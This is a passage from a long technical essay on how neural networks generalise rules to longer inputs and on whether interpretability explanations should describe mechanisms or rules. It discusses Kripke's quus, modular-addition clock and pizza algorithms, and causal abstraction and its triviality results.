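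The written steps are more informative than the scores. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote steps that lead to 100000, then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its last step. About half of the carries it wrote were right, no better than if it had written the same carry every time.

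Some other process must have produced most of those answers. Someone who checked only the sums might have concluded that the model was following the procedure in the prompt. Two ordinary procedures for addition give the same sums, so this mistake doesn't require an exotic function like quus.

### What a learner reads

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) argue that finite evidence can settle which rule some learners follow. Whether it does depends on what affects the learner's next action. They call all of this the learner's situation, which includes the current symbol, the learner's internal state and anything it has just retrieved from memory.

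He and Wu call a number a coordinate if longer inputs give it values that never occur on shorter ones. A symbol's position in the string is one example, and the number of steps since the start is another. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, so it has only two possible values, yes and no, however long the input is.

Suppose a learner reverses a string of 0s and 1s by storing each symbol under its position and then looking up the positions in reverse. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, its training did not include position 41 and does not determine what it will do there.

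The other learner uses a counter. It stores the first symbol with the counter at 0, and adds one to the counter before storing each later symbol. To answer, it retrieves the symbol it stored when the counter last had its current value. It subtracts one from the counter before each further answer. On the string 011, it stores 0, 1 and 1 at the values 0, 1 and 2, then retrieves them from 2, 1 and 0 and outputs 110. The counter's value grows with the string, but the learner never reads that value and receives only the retrieved symbol.

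He and Wu count eight situations for this learner. We can arrive at that number by separating the first step of each phase from the later ones:

| Step | Symbol received or retrieved | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 or 1 | Store it |
| Later input | 0 or 1 | Move up, then store it |
| First answer | 0 or 1 | Output the retrieved symbol |
| Later answer | 0 or 1 | Move down, then output the retrieved symbol |

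Together, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce all eight situations. A string of 500 symbols takes a thousand steps, but each step is one of those eight. If the learner acts as the table specifies in all eight, it reverses every string that fits in its memory.

He and Wu formalize this contrast in a two-part theorem. The first part concerns a learner that reads a coordinate while it answers. Suppose the learner is right on every input up to length N. On some longer input, the coordinate takes a value that it never takes on inputs up to length N. A twin could behave identically except for giving a different answer whenever the coordinate has that value. No test up to length N can tell the two apart, yet they disagree on the longer input. This example has the same structure as quus, with the coordinate's new value in place of the number 57. The proof shows only that such a twin is possible,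 and doesn't establish whether training would ever produce one.

The second part concerns a learner that reads only coincidences, together with symbols, states and records from finite sets. It has finitely many possible situations and actions, so a table that assigns an action to each situation describes it completely. With eight situations and four actions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such tables. Some are right on every input, and each of the others has a shortest input on which it goes wrong. Since there are finitely many tables, these shortest inputs have a maximum length, which He and Wu call N_teach. A learner that is right on every input of length up to N_teach can't have a faulty table, so it is right on every input that its memory can hold.

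This answers Kripke's point that dispositions are finite. The learner's disposition is a finite table, but the learner uses it repeatedly, and short inputs are enough to expose any faulty table. The proof doesn't give the size of N_teach, which matters a lot for testing.

A learner with states to spare can answer correctly up to a very large input length before it first goes wrong. He and Wu show that if a correct procedure needs k states, a controller with (m + 2)k states can run it while counting the input symbols, and start giving wrong answers once the count reaches m + 1. If the procedure needs two states and the controller has 1,000, the controller can be right on every input of up to 498 symbols and wrong at 499.

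### Testing the theory

He and Wu built a machine to fit the theory, with a memory of fixed design and a trained controller. The controller is a recurrent network that moves three counters without receiving their values. Each counter consists of five rings, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, that advance together. The rings return to the same combined position after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps. This is the machine's range, the distance beyond which it can confuse one stored symbol with another.

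He and Wu trained their machine on 15 tasks, three times each, with strings of up to 40 symbols. It learned the training lengths in 30 runs, and 27 of those averaged at least 99 per cent on lengths 41 to 500. Of the 19 LSTM runs that learned the training lengths, 12 did as well on the longer strings. None of the 19 successful transformer runs did. The comparison is uneven because He and Wu gave their machine a memory well suited to many of these tasks, but it supports their claim about what such a memory makes possible.

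The machine fails beyond its range in a way that the theory predicts. If the range is L and the string has n random bits, with n greater than L, the first L answers are right and the rest are right half the time. The expected accuracy is

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With L = 2,310, the formula gives an accuracy of 75 per cent at 4,620 symbols. The measured accuracy on reversal matched the formula to within 0.27 percentage points on average.

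The decline looks much steeper if we require the whole string to be right, as Barman and colleagues did for sums. The machine gets the whole string right half the time when it is one symbol beyond the range, but only about once in a thousand attempts when it is ten symbols beyond. Accuracy collapses suddenly even though the controller is still following the same procedure.

He and Wu could check this by adding memory, which we only imagined doing with the calculator. They replaced the trained controllers' memory with rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which together have a range of 1,062,347, and did not retrain the controllers. The controllers then reversed strings of a million symbols without error, even the ones trained on strings of at most five symbols. This is good evidence that "it reverses strings, until its memory runs out" is the better explanation of the original machine.

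They also found a real case of quus when they trained the machine on binary sums of up to ten symbols. It learned a rule that agreed with addition on the sums used in training but differed on longer ones. When they trained it on sums of up to twenty symbols, the differences almost disappeared. Philosophers invented quus as a hypothetical rule, but training can produce rules like it when the examples are short.

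Another experiment suggests how to detect such rules early. He and Wu gave the controller the current step number as an extra input during training. Then, on strings of 31 to 40 symbols, they shifted the step number by up to 460, to values normal for much longer strings. The controllers trained on reversal, duplication and a task with a stack changed at most 0.05 per cent of their answers, and they were still exact at length 500. Those trained on modular arithmetic changed 33 to 55 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy at length 500 was only 29 to 67 per cent. Shifting the step number on short strings therefore revealed a dependence on it that ordinary tests on the same strings missed. This method works only if the researcher knows which quantity to shift.

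### Can inspection answer the sceptic?

He and Wu write that, for a learner that reads only coincidences, the step from short inputs to long ones is a deduction. But the deduction needs a premise about the mechanism, which can't be established from outputs alone.

The paper's own machine meets part of the theorem's premise by design, because the controller has no access to the counters' values. The premise also requires finitely many states, which is harder to meet in a useful way. The trained controller has 256 continuous activations, which noise during training only pushed towards a few discrete values. If a computer stores each activation in 32 bits, there are up to 2⁸¹⁹² combinations, which is finite but enough for a controller to count far beyond any length that anyone could test. The 27 successful runs are therefore evidence about what training tends to find, and the theorem doesn't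 guarantee that those controllers are right at every length.

Reading a network's parameters can reveal things that tests can't. Suppose an activation t counts the symbols so far, and a network adds max(0, t − 1000) to an otherwise correct answer. This extra term is zero on every string of up to 1,000 symbols, so patching in its value from another such string changes nothing. A researcher who describes only the parts that are active on the tested inputs will leave the term out, but one who reads every parameter will find the threshold of 1,000. A sceptic therefore can't just stipulate that a network might switch to another rule, because some arrangement of its parameters has to produce the switch.

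That arrangement can consist entirely of parts that also work on short inputs. The copying head whose score leads by 10, for example, has no hidden branch and no parameter that sets a threshold at 22,000 positions, yet its attention drops below one half at about that length. To rule out every such change, a researcher has to consider all the parameters and all the values that the activations can take, which amounts to a proof. Less complete checks narrow the list of candidate rules but don't reduce it to one.

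Even a proof about a network's behaviour assumes that the hardware will keep working. Goodman's problem of induction applies to this assumption too, since the chips' multiplying correctly today doesn't guarantee that they will do so tomorrow. But we make the same assumption about every machine, and we have far more evidence for it than for any claim about how a network treats strings it has never been run on.

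Kripke's question about mistakes remains, because the parameters might determine every output of the freezing parity network without determining whether its answer at the 1,001st symbol is an error. The people who train or use the network have to decide that by saying what they want it to do. Two researchers may disagree about whether the answer is an error, but if each describes the network completely, they will predict the same output for every input and the same effect for every intervention.

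## Is the explanation the mechanism inside the network or the rule it follows?

The file of a trained network's parameters, together with the instructions for using them, describes the network completely. Anyone who has both can work out the output for any input. But hardly anyone would call the file an explanation, so an explanation has to leave most of it out, and researchers disagree about what to keep. Some want the parts of the network that produce its behaviour. Others want the rule or pattern in what the network does, and care much less about which parts produce it.

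The neuroscientist David Marr gave this dispute its vocabulary in *Vision* (1982), where he separated three levels at which we can describe a machine that processes information. For a parity network, they might look like this:

| Marr's level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the machine compute, and why? | Whether the number of 1s is odd |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | It stores "even" or "odd" and switches at each 1 |
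| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | Matrix multiplications on a particular chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we already know essentially everything about a neural network at the implementational level. We still lack an account at the two levels above it.

### The case for mechanisms

The new mechanists are philosophers of science whose approach has been most successful in biology and neuroscience. Two of them, Bechtel and Abrahamsen, describe the aim as "explaining why by explaining how". On this view, a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the organization through which they produce the behaviour together.

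*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this view to neural networks. A researcher breaks the network's task into smaller operations, finds the part of the network that performs each one, and may then combine the parts in a model of the whole. In a network that recognises faces, for example, some layers detect edges, later ones detect eyes and noses, and the last ones combine these into a face. Rabiza warns that single neurons are often the wrong parts to look for, because it is hard to see what a neuron contributes by studying it alone.

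Ayonrinde and Jaburi build a similar view into their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They accept an explanation only if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that really exist, traces the causes from input to output without gaps, and is falsifiable. Matching the network's outputs, which they call behavioural faithfulness, is therefore not enough.

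They defend this demand by comparing a network to an oracle. If we know nothing about how an oracle reaches its answers, our only reason to believe the next one is that the earlier ones were right. When inputs can be arbitrarily long, that record always covers them only up to some length. Knowing how the network reaches its answers may give us an independent reason to trust it on longer inputs.

### The case for rules and patterns

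Marr argued that we can't understand a machine that processes information from its parts alone, and used a cash register as an example. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. These requirements explain why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them. They apply equally to a register with cogs and one with a chip, and taking either apart wouldn't reveal them.

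*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) makes a related argument about grammar. It relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, an abstraction that lets us describe and predict something much more briefly than we could by giving all the details. Grammatical subjects could be real in this sense even if a more detailed theory of language did not use them.

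Critics asked where such patterns are located in a language model. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply that a pattern can explain behaviour without corresponding to any single mechanism. For example, people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, even if they have never thought about it. Probably no single thing in their heads is this belief, but we still predict what people do from their beliefs.

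In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's first article, Millière objects that too many regularities count as real patterns. A grammar traditionally specifies how to build a sentence step by step, and Millière argues that researchers can test whether a language model carries out those steps. Futrell and Mahowald also want such tests, but doubt that the results will clearly identify one algorithm.

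Their first article borrows an example from Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating, so we can name the millionth decimal digit (it is 4) without working out the ones before it. Seeing 144 repeat a hundred times doesn't prove that it always will, but long division does. After the 8, the remainder is 80. Three digits later it is 80 again, so the same three steps must keep repeating. The proof depends on the procedure, not on the digits or on whether a person or a chip does the dividing. To prove a claim about every case, we therefore needed the middle one of Marr's levels, the algorithm.

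In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a trained model is a mathematical object and contains no causes. The same model can run on many computers, and if one malfunctions, we blame the computer and don't say that the model has changed. Buijsman concludes that the causes belong to the machines that run the model. We can still ask what the output would be if an input or parameter were different, much as we can with an equation.

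If Buijsman is right, "this network computes parity at every length" is a mathematical claim, and no number of correct runs would prove it. But this doesn't favour rules over mechanisms as explanations, because the network's parameters and intermediate values are as much a part of the mathematical object as its outputs are.

### Rules as approximations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took a position between these two in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He argued that rules describe a neural network the way Newton's laws describe moving objects. The rules can be very accurate, but the exact account is at a lower level, in the activations and connections.

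One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. Its answers obeyed Ohm's law if the question was well posed and it had unlimited time, but they could break the law if the question was contradictory or it had too little time. The network contained no rule stating the law, only many weak constraints, any of which the others could outweigh. Under good conditions, the combined effect of these constraints was to make the answers obey the law.

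McCoy describes a recent case in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. McCoy's team trained a network to favour the syllable patterns that one linguistic theory allows. The theory rules out some languages completely, but the network could still learn them if it had far more examples. McCoy suggests that both descriptions may be right. The theory's strict rule would describe Marr's computational level, and the network's graded preference would describe the algorithmic level.

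Physicists can calculate when Newton's laws stop being accurate enough because they also have a more exact theory. Anyone who claims that a network approximately follows a rule needs a similar calculation. For unbounded inputs, that calculation has to show whether the error stays small as the input grows.

### Adding around a circle

Modular addition is a good test of these positions because researchers have studied it closely. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number n, called the modulus. On a clock face, where n is 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

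Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers trained on this task with n = 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). "Grokking" is the name for what such networks do in training: they memorise the training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, begin to get new ones right. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained networks had a method, which they called the Fourier multiplication algorithm:

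1. Place each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πfa/n. The whole number f is called the frequency.
2. Combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs. This requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the rotation gives the remainder without a separate step. But one frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With n = 113 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. Adding the scores from a second frequency, say 41, gives the right answer 2 and the next-best answer about 1.84, a lead roughly a hundred times larger. The networks used between three and eight frequencies.

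Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues renamed this method the clock, in *The clock and the pizza*, and showed that other networks used a different one. A pizza network doesn't add the angles. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. If their angles are x and y, the midpoint is

cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The first factor is the distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. When the points are almost opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal. For the worst pairs with n = 113, the distance is 1.4 per cent of the circle's radius. A network that uses midpoints therefore has to rely on its other frequencies for those pairs,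 whereas a clock has no such weak spots.

A perfect clock and a perfect pizza give the same answers, and Zhong and colleagues found networks that contained both.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both conditions.

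This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but a prime such as 113 has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version. For example, a neuron's response might follow a cosine wave of frequency 11 that peaks at 0. If n is 66, the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, so it picks out the numbers with remainder 0 on division by 6. If n is 67, a prime, it responds most to 0, slightly less to 6 and 61, less again to 12 and 55, and so on. This gives a graded list of candidates instead of a sharp one. Neurons with other frequencies give other lists, and the right answer is the number that ranks high in all of them.

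McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. According to their formula, when n is 113, six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. When n is a million, 13 frequencies are enough.

They tested these ideas on transformers and simpler feed-forward networks with one to four layers. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks generally stayed as accurate, though the deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. The number of frequencies rose roughly with the logarithm of n for both prime and composite moduli. When n was 66, the networks tended to use the frequencies that give sharp lists.

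This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but weaker evidence that they share one algorithm, because McCracken and colleagues define a graded list so broadly that any wave-shaped neuron produces one, as they acknowledge in their proof. Earlier researchers had found waves in both clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues also can't explain one exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained number codes use every available frequency, about n/2 of them, but use far fewer when they gain another layer or trained codes.

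The clock and the pizza are different mechanisms, but one coarser description fits both. Whether we call that description *the* algorithm depends on how much detail we think an algorithm should include. Marr's levels don't settle this either, since McCracken and colleagues say at one point that the description belongs to his computational level.

### What the rule adds to a complete list

With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. A computer can run a small network on all of them, and if every answer is right, that proves the network adds correctly on every possible input.

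The rule is shorter than the list but adds nothing else about this network's outputs. It doesn't predict the answer to a new pair, because the list already covers every pair the network can take. The network has codes only for the numbers 0 to 112, so nobody can give it 200 + 300, even though the rule applies to that sum.

The mechanism adds more than the rule does. Two networks can give the same list of answers while one uses the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm, and they will react differently to interference. If we removed all but one frequency and added a little noise, the pizza network should first get pairs of nearly opposite numbers wrong, while the clock network's errors shouldn't depend on the difference between the numbers. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm also gives an estimate of how many frequencies we would find in a network trained with a different modulus.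 That estimate applies to an unlimited family of networks, each of which handles a limited set of inputs, rather than to one network that handles unlimited inputs.

The full list of outputs doesn't make the other explanations redundant. Researchers could list every answer these networks gave, but they still disagreed for years about how the networks produced them.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

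Researchers might make progress in determining whether two networks share an explanation without first agreeing on what the explanation is. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, based on the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Nobody can examine every such network, so they sample. They take the first network and change components that play no part in the task, which gives a variant with the same explanation. Then they ask whether the variant's activations are closer to those of the original or to those of the second network, where "close" means that a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other with little error. They repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn. If p is the proportion of comparisons in which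 the variant is closer to its own original, the score is

1 − |2p − 1|

If the two networks share an explanation, the variant should be closer to its original only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer to its original, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task where they knew the answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers built from the same program scored high, pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting transformer averaged 0.01. All 600 transformers were at least 96 per cent accurate, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by their outputs alone.

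The method also gave sensible results on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

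It doesn't remove the choice of how much detail to include. Sun and Toneva show that at one extreme, where an explanation includes every detail of a network, only an identical network can share it. At the other, where it includes only the outputs, every network with those outputs shares it. The clock and the pizza are different by the first standard and the same by the second.

Their comparison also covers only the inputs they choose, which for the language models were 200 sentences. If the parity network that freezes after 1,000 symbols is otherwise identical to one that freezes after 2,000, all their activations match on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The method would correctly show that they work in the same way on those strings, but it would not show which of them to trust on a string of 1,500.

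### What happens on longer inputs

Suppose a recurrent network used the clock method to add a long list of numbers modulo 113, rotating a point on a circle for each number it adds. Neighbouring answers are about 3.19 degrees apart, so the network gives a wrong answer once the point is more than 1.59 degrees off. If every rotation goes 0.01 degrees too far, the 160th total is the first wrong one.

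A mechanist could list this network's parts, what each one does and how they connect, and still miss the problem, because none of that changes between the first number and the 160th. The same is true of the copying head whose attention spreads out over a long input. Both networks fail because of the size of a quantity, and a diagram of parts and arrows needn't include sizes.

Knowing only the rule isn't enough either. "It adds modulo 113" is true of the first 159 totals, but we can't work out from the rule where it will stop being true. Smolensky would correctly call the rule an approximation, but we also need to know that the error grows with each number.

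The error doesn't have to build up. A second network could make the same 0.01-degree error on every turn and then move the point to the nearest of the 113 correct positions, so it would add lists of any length correctly. Both networks are meant to follow the same rule and turn the point equally inaccurately, but the first fails at 160 numbers, while the second never fails because it corrects the point after each turn.

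Mechanists and defenders of rules can each fix their account by using part of the other's. A mechanist can add the sizes of the errors, but needs the rule in order to define an error, while a defender of rules has to look inside the network to find the lengths at which the rule holds. Both have to specify which values in the network represent which quantities in the algorithm (here, the angle of the point represents the running total), and for which inputs. This is too easy if any matching is allowed, however contrived, because almost any network can then be matched with almost any algorithm.

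## When does a network count as carrying out a given algorithm?

Suppose a rock warming in the sun measures 15, 16, 17 and 18 degrees in four successive minutes. If we let 15, 16 and 18 stand for "odd" and 17 for "even", the rock passes through odd, odd, even and odd, as the two-state parity machine does on the string 1011. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping matches its successive states with those of the computation. The rock passes that test, though nobody thinks it is checking parity. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made "triviality" objections of this kind famous.

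The mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. If the third symbol had been 0, the parity machine would have stayed in "odd" at that step, but nothing we could do to the rock corresponds to changing the symbol. Later theories therefore also required the system's parts to affect one another as the computation specifies. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this requirement precise for neural networks using causal abstraction, a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm under which interventions on one match interventions on the other.

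### Matching interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and apply the functions in order until every variable has a value. An intervention overrides one or more of the functions, for example by fixing a variable at 1 regardless of its inputs. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and we can write an algorithm as a causal model too.

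Call the network L and the algorithm H, for "low-level" and "high-level". We need two translations. One, τ, turns a full set of activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if, for every intervention i in some chosen set,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same values.

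*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. The translation does not use activations outside these groups.

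### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has a variable S₁ for whether the first pair matches, a variable S₂ for whether the second does, and an output that is "yes" when S₁ and S₂ are equal.

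Their hand-built network takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and works as follows:

1. The first layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The first two add up to the distance A = |x₁ − x₂|, and the other two to B = |x₃ − x₄|.
2. The second layer computes max(0, A − B), max(0, B − A), A and B.
3. The output is max(0, |A − B| − 0.99(A + B)). Zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

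The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. With a plus sign, the output would be positive whenever either pair differed, so the network would wrongly answer "no" when both did. With the minus sign, and inputs of 0 or 1, it is always right:

| First pair | Second pair | A | B | Value before negatives become zero | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
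| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

To align the algorithm with the network, we match S₁ with the first two activations in the first layer and S₂ with the other two, reading each pair as "same" when its activations are equal. We can then try an interchange intervention. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the network outputs "no". On 1, 0, 0, 0, the first two activations are 1 and 0. If we copy those two values into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1, then A and B are both 1 and the output becomes "yes". The algorithm gives the same result when we set S₁ to "different" while S₂ is already "different".

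The match depends on which inputs we allow. Geiger and colleagues equate each input with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. We can work out what would happen if the same network received any numbers at all. When A and B are both above zero, the right answer is "yes", which requires

|A − B| ≤ 0.99(A + B)

If A is the larger, this becomes 0.01A ≤ 1.99B, or A ≤ 199B. The network is right only if neither distance is more than 199 times the other. With A = 1,000 and B = 1, the result is 999 − 990.99 = 8.01, and the network outputs "no" even though both pairs differ. As with the copying head, no special part switches on when the ratio passes 199.

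The match also depends on which interventions we allow. Suppose we force the first two activations to 5 and 5, which no input of 0s and 1s produces. The translation maps them to "same" because they are equal, but the rest of the network treats them as different because they add up to 10. Constructive abstraction avoids this mismatch by leaving the translation undefined for values that no input produces.

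*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the network for three shapes, each encoded as two numbers. The distances between the shapes (about 1.30, 1.58 and 1.62) are similar enough to cause no trouble. There are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to take one comparison from another input, and 531,441 ways to take both comparisons from other inputs. A computer can check all of these, so it is certain that this network carries out the algorithm on those 81 inputs.

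### Variables spread over several activations

Training rarely produces anything so tidy. A trained network often spreads one quantity over several activations and uses each activation for several quantities. *Causal Abstraction* has a small example in which two inputs, each 0 or 1, reach the next layer after a rotation through 20 degrees:

| First input | Second input | First activation | Second activation |
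|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Neither activation holds either input, but rotating the pair of activations back through 20 degrees recovers both inputs, and we can then change one without changing the other. A reversible recoding like this is a translation. It loses no information, because each set of activations corresponds to exactly one set of values for the new variables.

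Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation before the grouping. Under their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", a network carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the pairs task and could match groups of its activations with the algorithm only after they rotated the activations of a hidden layer.

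The principle is a necessary condition, and it admits some odd cases. One example is a circuit with two middle variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing downstream uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. This circuit doesn't seem to compare the two comparisons. Yet if we define S₁ as D₁ and S₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree, the recoded circuit is the natural algorithm. The recoding requires a strange intervention, though. To set S₁ to "same", we have to hold D₁ at "same" and also give D₂ a new function that ignores the first pair, which D₂ never did on its own.

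### Any network, any algorithm

If we may use any translation at all, the principle rules out almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite strings over an alphabet are countable, so the theorem allows unbounded inputs.
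- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves the whole input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with an activation for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output on every input.

The interventions in the theorem are interchange interventions, including ones that copy a value from a run that already had an intervention. The proof builds an alignment map one layer at a time. Only countably many states of a layer can occur, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can ensure that no two states share a value in any coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and we can read the value of any variable in the algorithm from it.

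An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different inputs, and most mixtures correspond to no input. The map can be chosen to send each of these mixtures to activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's output. A small enough change to suitable activations leaves the output unchanged, so uncountably many activations produce each output, and there are always enough to choose from.

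In the pairs task, when each value is 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs. Swapping one variable between them gives 256 combinations, of which 240 mix two different inputs. For each of the 240, such a map has an entry that someone chose because it gives the right answer. The map therefore supplies the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes little more than the ability to output "yes" and "no". When the inputs include every finite string, the map needs infinitely many entries, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a formula that generates them. Without such a formula, the explanation needs an endless list, which makes it no better than the crude table of answers.

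The hand-built pairs network violates the assumption that each layer preserves the whole input. A rival algorithm could compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. With only 0s and 1s, its outputs match the original's on all 16 inputs, because both algorithms answer "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both produce a first layer of zeros, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first input. No map, however contrived, can recover that difference from identical activations, so the causal test rejects the rival for this network.

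A recurrent network with finitely many hidden states must also give the same state to many different strings, so the theorem doesn't cover it when strings can be any length. The theorem applies more readily to transformers, because they keep activations for every position. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting parameters preserves its input in every layer with probability 1.

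### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a map exists, but researchers still have to find it. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map. It runs an interchange intervention, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the map without changing the network. Researchers then report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree.

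Sutter and colleagues compared maps that leave the activations unchanged, linear maps that amount to rotations, and flexible maps that are reversible neural networks. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary that Sun and Toneva used. The algorithm for this task had a single intermediate variable, which represented the order of the names. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, both after training and with random parameters.

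With flexible maps, accuracy was 100 per cent for random models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's assumptions, and the ability to do it must have come from the map. The flexible maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

On the pairs task, flexible maps scored over 80 per cent with an untrained network. In trained networks, the comparisons were much harder to locate in the third layer than in the first when the maps were linear, but easy to locate in every layer when the maps were flexible. Where a network appears to store a variable may therefore depend on the map.

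Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the rest in one step, but all three kinds of map stayed at around 50 per cent. They suspect that their flexible map was too small. More importantly, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names.

### Can the match predict anything new?

Geiger and colleagues do not regard the theorem as fatal. Under its assumptions, one can always control the network in terms of notions such as "same shape", and on some accounts a causal explanation should provide this kind of control. They are even inclined to say that a network carries out an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some translation. But they add that the control may exist only in principle, because the interventions can be too complicated for anyone to find or perform.

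Their main reply is that people want more from an explanation than a match on a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a child does well on the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child uses the natural algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the explanation was wrong or at best limited to shapes and faces.

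The prediction works only if the network itself turns new inputs into the right values of the algorithm's variables. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because its entries for the old inputs do not determine its entries for new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues on language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which does not affect the comparison. Huang and colleagues located the variables for such tasks using only linear maps, and could then better predict whether a model would answer the variants correctly.

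Based on this reply, a researcher could test long inputs more strictly by training the map on strings of up to 40 symbols, freezing it, and then repeating the interchange interventions on strings of 500. A map that had merely stored answers should fail, as the map for names did. Success would be good evidence that the network itself represents the algorithm's variables, but only at the lengths tested.

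### Which maps to allow

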